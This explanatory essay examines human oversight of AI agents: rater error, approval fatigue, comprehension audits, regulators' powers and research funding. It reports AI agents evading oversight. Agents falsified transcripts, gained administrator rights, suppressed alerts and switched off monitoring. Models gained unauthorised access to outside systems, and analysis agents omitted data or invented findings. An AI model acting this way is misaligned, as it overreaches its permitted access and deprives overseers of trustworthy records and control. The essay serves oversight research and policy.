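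Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The reviewers had only the report, so they could assess whether the argument for these claims was coherent but could not check it against the underlying transcripts and monitoring logs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

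Giving an outside assessor more access doesn't necessarily give the public more to examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could publish that finding but could not make Anthropic act on it.

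California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has legal powers that METR lacks. His office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is accurate, it shows that an outsider with legal powers can learn of incidents that a company has not disclosed voluntarily.

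The state wants binding orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted a million misled users instead, they would come to $5 billion. The orders may matter more than either sum, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

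Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". To prove that, lawyers need to establish what OpenAI knew and when, not how each agent reasoned. Some of this evidence may already be public. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. That doesn't prove anyone should have expected the models to attack another company, but a court could reasonably ask what OpenAI did about this behaviour.

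In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The case shows that a forum can demand answers from an AI company, but because no court has ruled on any of this, it does not yet show that doing so changes what the company does.

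### When the harm can't be undone

A review helps most when the same thing might happen again. After the booking company's outage, the reviewer can make the company fix its access controls before another deletion. But sometimes the next accident happens before the fix. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and within weeks the manufacturer and US regulators warned pilots that faulty sensor data could force the aircraft's nose down. Airlines kept flying the model until regulators around the world grounded it after a second crash, in Ethiopia the following March.

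A review after a catastrophic failure may come too late to protect anything. The prospect of punishment might still make a company careful beforehand, but only up to a point. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company can't lose more than it has, so it may have too little reason to prevent harm that costs more than its assets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $50 billion and its system could cause $500 billion of damage. A precaution costing $1 billion would lower the chance of that damage by one percentage point:

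`Expected damage avoided: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion`

`Expected loss the company avoids: 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion`

The precaution is well worth having, but the company saves money by skipping it, even if a court would certainly make it pay everything it owns. A higher fine wouldn't help, because the company can't pay more than that. Insurance requirements or personal penalties for executives might help, but it is more direct to require approval before the system runs, through a licence or the kind of justification that Green proposes. The research on audits and crashes is less useful here, because the licensing body has to judge the chance of something that hasn't happened yet.

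### Records and analysis that come from AI

Reviewers have long depended on records that the people under review could falsify. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditors had for years relied on documents from the company and a trustee, without checking directly with the bank where Wirecard said it held cash. The bank kept its own records, which the auditors could have asked for. A reviewer of AI agents may have no independent records to check.

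Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsification they found was small and easy to spot, and the agents appeared to be testing the technique. Most transcripts were also missing some activity. By 19 July, other agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

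Even with perfect records, no team could have read them all. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of fast reading. At only a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 36 working years to read. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation.

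These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

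Companies that investigate themselves have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, with AI agents' help, for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

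Preparing to answer an outsider's questions therefore exposed something the company's own search had missed. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, and if the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the models under review, a search of any size could miss it. An outside reviewer could reduce that risk by using a model from another developer, or by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the analysis finds.

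The non-transfer argument is much stronger here. A reviewer who can't follow the transcripts depends on AI analysis much as a rater depends on a patch's reassuring explanation. Unlike the rater, she can require the company in advance to keep records that its agents can't reach. Without those records, she may know who signed an approval but not what the agent did afterwards. Manheim and Homewood point out that reviewing logs for past errors works only if the reviewers can tell what happened.

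### When nobody at the company understands the work

Bovens's definition assumes that the actor can explain itself. At an AI company where agents write most of the code, the staff may not be able to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore. If a reviewer asked such staff why a system failed, they could only pass on the agent's explanation.

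In October 2026 the three researchers proposed testing for this directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering work and ask the people responsible to explain it. The process has six stages:

1. The auditors, who need expert knowledge of their own, learn how the company works.
2. They follow its projects and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
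3. They select work to audit, partly at random and partly because something looks risky.
4. They question the responsible staff and give a grade.
5. The company fixes any problems or appeals to a review board.
6. The board studies the results over time and adjusts the process.

The meeting resembles an oral exam. Staff get short notice, so they have little time to cram. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question. The required depth varies:

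| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside a model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands how large models work. Staff don't have to understand them better than the rest of the industry does.

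The audit's possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The audit is meant to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review.

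Auditors can check only a sample. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail, and auditors choose *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is:

`1 − (1 − f)^n`

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Like spot checks of an agent's actions, audits will probably miss a single bad case.

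Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations to see whether human attention is already slipping. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for these pull requests, and to 36% for those that used AI. Among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests with automated tools, the share reviewed by a person fell from about half to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

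Reviewers seem to be spreading their attention over more code rather than working less. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, while each line received 46% as many comments. Together, these figures imply roughly 30% more comments per contributor, though they cover somewhat different groups. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of understanding, and companies' private code may differ from public code. The figures are a reason to run comprehension audits, but they can't show what the audits would find.

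No company has tried one yet, and even the proposed pilot would have no power to stop development. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it, the problem the Gujarat experiment addressed. Bodkin and colleagues suggest the law could require audits and prevent companies from choosing their auditors.

They also connect their proposal to a scale of assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues (2026), which runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors should have deep access for months and the authority to interview staff. METR's six days at OpenAI and its October review of a single report fall well short of that. Comprehension audits would need at least AAL-2, because auditors can't prepare good questions about work they have only just seen.

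If agents' work outgrows human understanding, honest staff will start to fail these audits. Those failures would be useful, because the audit only requires someone to notice that people don't understand the work and to stop the release. But the auditors have to understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer. If a team sincerely repeats an agent's fluent but mistaken explanation, an auditor who knows no more than the team may pass them.

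## How the three roles affect one another

An experienced overseer could object that the three roles overlap in practice. When the booking company's engineer approves a command, the company may train its agent on that approval, and a regulator may later ask the company why he gave it. If he was too tired to read the request, the command still runs, the agent may learn from a bad label, and the company cannot justify the approval to the regulator. Studying each role separately would then miss how one lapse can cause all three failures.

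The objection is right that failures spread, but the evidence is much better for some routes than for others.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that begins with approval fatigue. A tired overseer accepts a plan's rationale because it reads well, when an alert one might have studied the plan and withheld approval. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then scrutinise those plans even less.

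Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and did not test it. Its steps have very different support:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve requests with little scrutiny | Observed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands |
| Developers train on approvals | Observed at some companies. Cursor trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Training favours what people approve over what is correct | Partly observed, mainly as sycophancy in chatbots |
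| Smoother output makes overseers less careful | Indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
| The cycle repeats and gets worse | Conjecture |

Fatigue alone would not produce the loop. An engineer who approves everything gives every plan the same label, so his approvals teach the model nothing about which plans are better. For training to go in the wrong direction, tired people have to be choosy about the wrong things, for instance by sending back long plans and accepting short ones. The following approval rates are invented:

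| Engineer | Sound plan that lists its risks | Flawed plan that is easy to skim | What the approvals favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90% | 30% | The sound plan, by 60 points |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Skims | 80% | 95% | The flawed plan, by 15 points |

If engineers who skim make a share *t* of the decisions and alert engineers make the rest, the sound plan's lead in percentage points is:

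`60 × (1 − t) − 15 × t`

The lead disappears when *t* reaches 80%. Below that, skimming weakens the signal without reversing it, so more labels can compensate. They can't correct a reversed signal.

Nobody seems to have measured whether tired reviewers more often approve everything or choose badly. Claude Code's users accept almost every permission prompt, which looks more like approving everything. They are more selective about plans, so a model could learn much more from those decisions, including any mistakes in them.

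Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. They also suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. Such a shift would be a useful warning, though it might also occur because people give the agent different work late in the day. A more direct test would be to train one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of people's sessions and another on approvals from the end, then show both copies' plans to fresh reviewers.

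They also worry that an agent might predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, and choose its explanations or timing accordingly. Agents have concealed failures in experiments, but it is still speculative that they would time this for when a reviewer is tired.

The booking company could break the loop by keeping approvals out of its training data, or by using only those from engineers who had recently caught a planted error. Either policy would protect the next version of the agent but wouldn't stop tonight's bad command, because the engineer would be just as tired.

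### Whether people check more when they have to answer for it

Accountability might improve runtime control by giving overseers a reason to check. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the problem that researchers hoped accountability would solve. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each, and half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

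The aid also recommended six actions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though the researchers had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly than those without it, about 89 compared with 84, so removing it would have been a poor remedy.

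In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried making people answer for their work in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found similarly that responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced the bias in a flight simulation.

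*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar pattern in a different task. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable.

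Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead them to miss a problem or follow bad advice, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's demand adds little. Pilots resemble trained overseers more closely than students do, so their result deserves considerable weight.

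*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from reminding people of their responsibility. Participants shortlisted job applicants using an AI system's dashboard. One group received general information, another learned that the system could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Only the group warned about errors checked more than the group given general information. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

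That result doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments, because being responsible for a decision is different from expecting to explain it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as readiness to account for one's conduct. Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves but didn't know to whom. A line on the engineer's screen that reads "you are responsible for this action" meets neither condition very well.

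Wilkins points out that a researcher was present as an authority figure in the earlier experiments, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. To test the first point, Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three closely related measures out of 11: the resources players shared, their own score and their partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, which was the measure of accountability. This is weak evidence that accountability works without an authority figure present.

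These experiments suggest that accountability would make some people check more, at least for a while. They don't show that it would keep an engineer alert through months of harmless requests.

These studies also don't test institutional accountability, since the participants were individuals answering to a researcher. A regulator puts pressure on a company, and the company's engineers feel it only if the company passes it on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites the early accountability research to predict that audits would encourage staff to understand their work better, but treats this as a secondary benefit. That seems right, since an audit that can stop a release would be useful even if it made nobody more careful.

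### When the nearest operator takes the blame

A company can also respond to the pressure by shifting blame onto the people who operate its systems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents in which responsibility fell on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built or managed it.

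One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

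Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also said the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Focusing on the operators drew attention away from people who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

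Elish uses case histories, which can show how misplaced blame arises but not how often. The cases still show a limit of the accountability experiments, in which Skitka's students had accurate instruments and needed only to check them. At Three Mile Island, checking the tank more closely would have made the operators more confident in a mistake.

The booking company's engineer may be in the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he reads one request in five and his screen shows the problem in half of the harmful ones. He catches 10% of harmful requests. If the threat of discipline makes him read twice as many, he catches 20%. If he reads every one, he still catches only 50%, because his screen doesn't show the problem in the other half.

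A regulator's fine could lead the company to redesign that screen, limit the agent's access or reduce the number of requests. The company could also respond by dismissing the engineer and giving the next one the same screen and workload. Staff who expect blame also have a reason to conceal near misses, which are among the records a reviewer most needs. Accountability is therefore more likely to improve runtime control when the consequences fall on whoever decides what the engineer sees and how long he has.

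### One person in two roles

The person best placed to observe a system is often already part of it. Baum and Laux use the term *role duality* for a person who is both a necessary part of a decision process and an overseer of it, like the driver who confirms her car's lane changes and can also override its route. One person can do both jobs, and taking part in a process keeps her familiar with it. But it may also leave her without the distance she needs to criticise it, and it can create conflicts of interest.

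Suppose the booking company asks the engineer who approved the deletion to check it the next morning. He starts out believing that the records were duplicates, because that is why he approved the deletion. He may consult the same summary from the agent, and he has a reason to hope he was right. If he missed a mistake in the afternoon, there is a good chance he will miss it again.

A colleague has less reason to defend the approval, but if she reads only the agent's summary, she could make the same mistake. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. People did better if they had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's advice. Adding a person therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. She also needs her own source of information, such as the database's log,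 and some idea of what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should be its overseer. This is difficult with a coding agent, since its user is usually the person who wants the job finished. Baum and Laux suggest two responses when no separate overseer is available at the moment of decision. An organisation can assign someone elsewhere in it to review patterns or compliance. It can also design the system to reveal disagreements between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. For instance, the engineer might see a warning that 3,000 of the supposed duplicates have different email addresses. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither response removes the tension.

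### One engineer counted as three safeguards

The roles can affect one another and still need different evidence, because a role is a function and one person can perform several. Suppose the booking company's risk assessment lists three human safeguards. Engineers' decisions train the agent, an engineer approves every command that changes live data, and an engineer reviews the logs each week. The same man does all three. The company assumes that each safeguard catches 80% of harmful commands, and that the agent proposes ten a month:

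`10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 a month, or about one a year`

Two of those factors don't belong in the calculation. Training has already had its effect by the time the agent proposes the ten commands, and the weekly review comes after the deletion. Only his approval decision can stop a command:

`10 × 0.2 = 2 a month, or 24 a year`

The review could reduce the number in later months if it led the company to change something. But the engineer would be looking for mistakes among commands he had already judged harmless. His review would also not be institutional accountability, since no outsider takes part.

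The company would need to test each function to find out whether the safeguards work. It could measure the reviewer's false-approval rate by planting harmful commands among the requests he reviews. It could find out what his decisions teach the agent by training one copy with them and another without them. To learn whether anybody can hold the company to account, an outsider would have to demand its records and see whether its conduct changed. The reviewer could do well on the planted commands while his decisions trained the agent badly, and neither result would show whether the company is willing to answer questions.

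The links between roles do affect how long such evidence stays valid. If the company measures his false-approval rate and then starts training the agent on his approvals, the measurement may soon be out of date, for the same reason that findings about raters are fragile.

The company could still turn the log review into a real second safeguard. If the database kept deleted records for a week and a different engineer checked its own log every day, she could restore them before they were lost. If she also caught 80% of harmful deletions, and her mistakes were independent of his, the permanent losses would fall to:

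`10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a month, or about five a year`

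## What the distinction changes in arguments over research funding

Testing each role separately takes more studies, and so more funding, than testing "human oversight" once. Two large funders, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), have published what they want from researchers. Both already divide the subject, though not by role.

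### What the Alignment Project asked for

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. New backers later raised the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications in February 2026. The £27 million averages about £450,000 per project. AISI had planned another round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason.

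AISI divides cognitive science, one of the project's research areas, into three parts. One concerns raters' systematic errors. Besides the proposals for pooling and weighting ratings, AISI asks whether giving raters more time to think is worth collecting fewer ratings, and which questions raters should ask the model they are judging.

Another part covers trials of scalable oversight with human participants, who can stand in for AI models that aren't yet capable enough. AISI points to earlier experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Theorists have since designed a form of debate meant to avoid the problem of hidden flaws, and AISI wants someone to test it with human debaters.

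The remaining part is about "human auditing", which here means a person examining an agent's suspicious actions. Despite the name, this is runtime control. AISI expects automated filters to do most of the monitoring but a person to confirm any disruptive response. It wants to know how auditors can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is harmless, and how they cope with unfamiliar code. AISI says it is funding this work because control methods are usable now, without a research breakthrough.

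*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the team deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also cautions that a longer description does not mean higher priority.

The February announcement lists cognitive science among the winning fields but doesn't give that field's share of the money. None of the three projects it describes is a study of human overseers. One is an AI system whose reasoning is designed to be easier to inspect, one applies the economics of incentives to AI, and one is meant to make training more predictable. AISI names its selection criteria, such as feasibility and relevance, but not its reasons for individual awards.

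### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes a plan to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research in 21 areas. It marks eight areas as favourites and sets a high bar for funding three others.

People's mistakes are central to only one area, "Reward hacking of human oversight", which has no star. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required applicants to study cases where the human ratings themselves were wrong, and not just a reward model trained on them. The funder preferred projects that tested whether models exploit such mistakes over projects that only observed them. A suggested project in a starred area, "Control evaluations", also includes human auditors. Most of the listed areas focus on the model, though researchers might need people in a few of them, for example to test whether a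 model can predict which of its mistakes a supervisor will catch.

Open Philanthropy does not explain why the rater area has no star, but it says the whole list is biased towards areas its evaluators know. A missing star is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy considers research on people less valuable.

Research on institutions falls under a separate call for governance proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives the deadline for that call as 25 January 2026. The call's six subjects are technical governance, policy development, frontier company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving describes frontier company policy as work on practices that leading AI companies could adopt voluntarily or be required to adopt.

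| Call | Training signal | Runtime control | Institutional accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cognitive science area | Rater error, and trials of debate with people | People auditing agents' suspicious actions | Nothing specific |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | One unstarred area | One suggested project in a starred area | Outside its scope |
| Coefficient Giving's governance call | Not a listed subject | Not a listed subject | Company policy, law and policy development |

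A study of raters and a study of regulators would not normally compete in the same Open Philanthropy call. They could still compete when the funder decides how much to spend on each call. At that point, an objection to "human oversight research" could reduce funding for the regulator study because of a weakness that only the rater study has.

### The case for studying people

The argument for funding this research is older than today's chatbots. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that developers who train AI on people's answers need to know how well people answer. Because language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. That allowed research to start early, but no human debater could show what a superhuman one would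 do. Models can now debate, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, so most of the original reason for using human debaters is gone, though the reason for using human judges remains.

Irving also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. They argue that alignment is "largely, a human problem" because human judgement matters at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing a working system. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris and other colleagues, adds that psychologists have studied for decades how irrelevant options or an initial number can distort a choice, but that researchers have rarely applied these findings to people judging free-form text. Several of the people who wrote these papers work at AISI, which funds the kind of research they recommend.

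Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. The table assigns each to the roles it seems to affect most.

| Bottleneck | Roles most affected | At the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Training signal, runtime control | The rater prefers the patch with the reassuring explanation |
| Plural and contested values | Training signal, institutional accountability | Customers disagree about who should get first choice of appointments |
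| Limited attention and throughput | Runtime control | The engineer reaches his thirtieth request of the afternoon |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Runtime control, institutional accountability | The reviewer has to judge whether a second approval would have prevented the outage |
| Expertise-limited verification | Training signal, and the technical parts of the other two | The rater can't tell whether the patch works |

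Only the last bottleneck, expertise-limited verification, gets worse simply because a system knows more than its overseer. Attention runs short when agents produce more work, even if the work is easy to understand. Customers would disagree about appointments even if the company used a paper diary. Biased judgement is a mixed case, because people's biases may stay the same while training teaches a model to exploit them. The non-transfer argument is therefore mainly an objection to research on expertise-limited verification, and a funder who rejects the whole programme because of it would also lose research on problems to which the argument barely applies.

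Jain and colleagues make a related argument, that scalable oversight is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction. Their fact-checking experiments partly support this, because changing what raters saw changed their accuracy while the AI stayed the same. But the description fits raters and engineers much better than reviewers, because a better interface doesn't give a regulator the power to demand a company's logs.

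Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use data, took a more qualified view in a 2024 blog post. She thought machine-learning researchers could probably learn to collect ratings well without help from specialists in human-computer interaction. She saw the specialists' real contribution as questioning the goal itself, much as a good statistician may tell a client to collect different data instead of analysing what they have. But she thought machine-learning researchers had little incentive to want this help.

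A commenter gave what he took to be the usual alignment researcher's reply, that an advanced system might manipulate people to achieve a hidden goal, and it isn't clear how a better interface would help. That is a good reason not to fund interface research alone, but the interface could still matter because someone may have to decide whether to approve such a system's proposed actions.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

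Open Philanthropy also expects many techniques that work on early transformative AI to fail later, because most of them rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. It therefore wants some fundamental research that could lead to methods for superintelligence. But it gives equal prominence to keeping agents of roughly human ability under control, and findings that no longer hold once systems become superhuman can still serve that aim.

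*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* goes further in one respect and calls the alignment of superhuman systems "an ML [machine learning] problem". Like Voudouris and colleagues, it starts from the observation that people won't reliably supervise systems that outperform them, but the two papers disagree about whether to work on the model or on the supervision. That choice makes sense for raters, because a better training method might reduce how much depends on them. It makes less sense for regulators, since no training method can make a company hand over its records.

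A separate objection is that companies will pay for usability research anyway. If customers find an agent's approval screen confusing, the company that sells the agent has a commercial reason to fix it, so a charity should spend its money on something else. This objection applies whether or not the findings transfer.

Funders already use versions of this test. Open Philanthropy offered grants for work on models that put more of their reasoning into words only if the work went further than commercial researchers already had reason to go. In its area on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, it excluded models' honest mistakes, partly because it expected developers to fix those as their models improved. It set no such condition for research on raters. AISI runs a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund. UK AISI's *Grants* asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur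 without this funding".

Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts gives the commercial argument some support. The company paid for the test and published the results even though its testers did badly, but the results also supported a product change it wanted to make. A company has less reason to look for evidence that its customers should work more slowly. Commercial incentives can even favor sycophancy, because users may prefer a model that flatters them.

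Companies may also leave some research unpublished. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. This is a single account, in an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI itself says that AI laboratories have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. It also wants outsiders to do research that would matter even if today's main methods fail to scale.

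AI companies have the least commercial reason to fund research on institutional accountability. A company has an obvious interest in knowing whether customers like its approval screen, but hardly any interest in paying to find out which legal powers would force it to change.

### The same objections to three proposals

Imagine that a funder receives three proposals about human oversight.

The first team wants to pay 300 people to judge a current chatbot's answers to questions with known answers, and then report how often these people accept wrong ones. The argument that results won't transfer to later models is strong here, because the chatbot's successor may make different mistakes. The team could answer this objection by training a model on the ratings and asking the same people to judge that model's answers, which would also be closer to what Open Philanthropy said it preferred.

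An approval-prompt study would randomly assign working engineers to one of two screens for several weeks. One screen would show an agent's command and its summary. The other would replace the summary with a list of what the command would change. The researchers would plant simulated harmful commands at random times and count how many the engineers refuse. The non-transfer argument is weaker against this proposal, because engineers will still get tired and a list of affected records will still be readable when agents are more capable. It does apply to commands whose effects nobody can work out, so the researchers should report those results separately. The commercial argument is stronger, because companies that sell agents can run this experiment cheaply on their own users and may already be doing so.

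To study audit powers, a regulator would randomly divide 200 companies that use AI agents into three groups. It could send written questions to the first group, inspect the records of the second, and both inspect the records of the third and suspend its agents. A year later, independent testers would check whether the companies had fixed known weaknesses in their access controls. The objection that AI will become superhuman has little force here, because the study measures how managers respond to the prospect of inspection. The objection would matter more if agents could falsify the records.

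The audit study has its own transfer problem. The 200 companies would mostly be ordinary businesses, and a handful of wealthy AI developers might respond differently to the same powers. But that difference exists today and is unrelated to the capability gap. A funder could reasonably reject the proposal because of it, and should then give that as the reason.

| Proposal | Non-transfer argument | Commercial argument |
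|---|---|---|
| Rater accuracy on a current chatbot | Strong, unless the team retrains the model and tests again | Fairly strong, since developers need to know how good their labels are |
| Approval prompts for agents | Weak for attention, stronger for commands nobody can follow | Strong, except where safety would slow customers down |
| Audit powers | Weak, apart from records that agents can alter | Very weak |

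### Value now, neglect and cost

Whether a finding transfers is only one of the things a funder needs to know. Research can be worth paying for because it prevents harm before superhuman systems arrive. It can be a poor use of money because somebody else would have done it, or because it costs too much. A rough formula keeps these considerations apart:

`value per unit of cost = (N + p × L) × (1 − a) / C`

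*N* is the finding's value before superhuman systems arrive, and *L* is its value afterwards if it still holds. *p* is the chance that it still holds, *a* is the chance that someone else would have produced and published it anyway, and *C* is the cost. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Study | N | L | p | a | C | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
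| Rater accuracy | 2 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Approval prompts | 8 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Audit powers | 6 | 10 | 60% | 10% | 5 | 2.2 |

If the funder decides that nothing learned from the approval-prompt study will transfer, the study's score falls from 3.0 to 2.0, which is still above the rater study's. If the funder instead thinks there is a 90% chance that companies would publish the same result, the score falls to 0.6 and the study drops to last place. The commercial argument can therefore lower this proposal's score more than the non-transfer argument, even though non-transfer sounds like the more fundamental objection.

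Cost matters most for the audit study. Of the three studies, its results are the most likely to transfer and it is the least likely to happen without a grant, but it ranks second because it is expensive. A cheaper design could compare companies before and after a regulator gains a new power. If that halved the cost and was equally informative, the audit study would rank first. It would probably be less informative, though, because other things change at the same time as the law.

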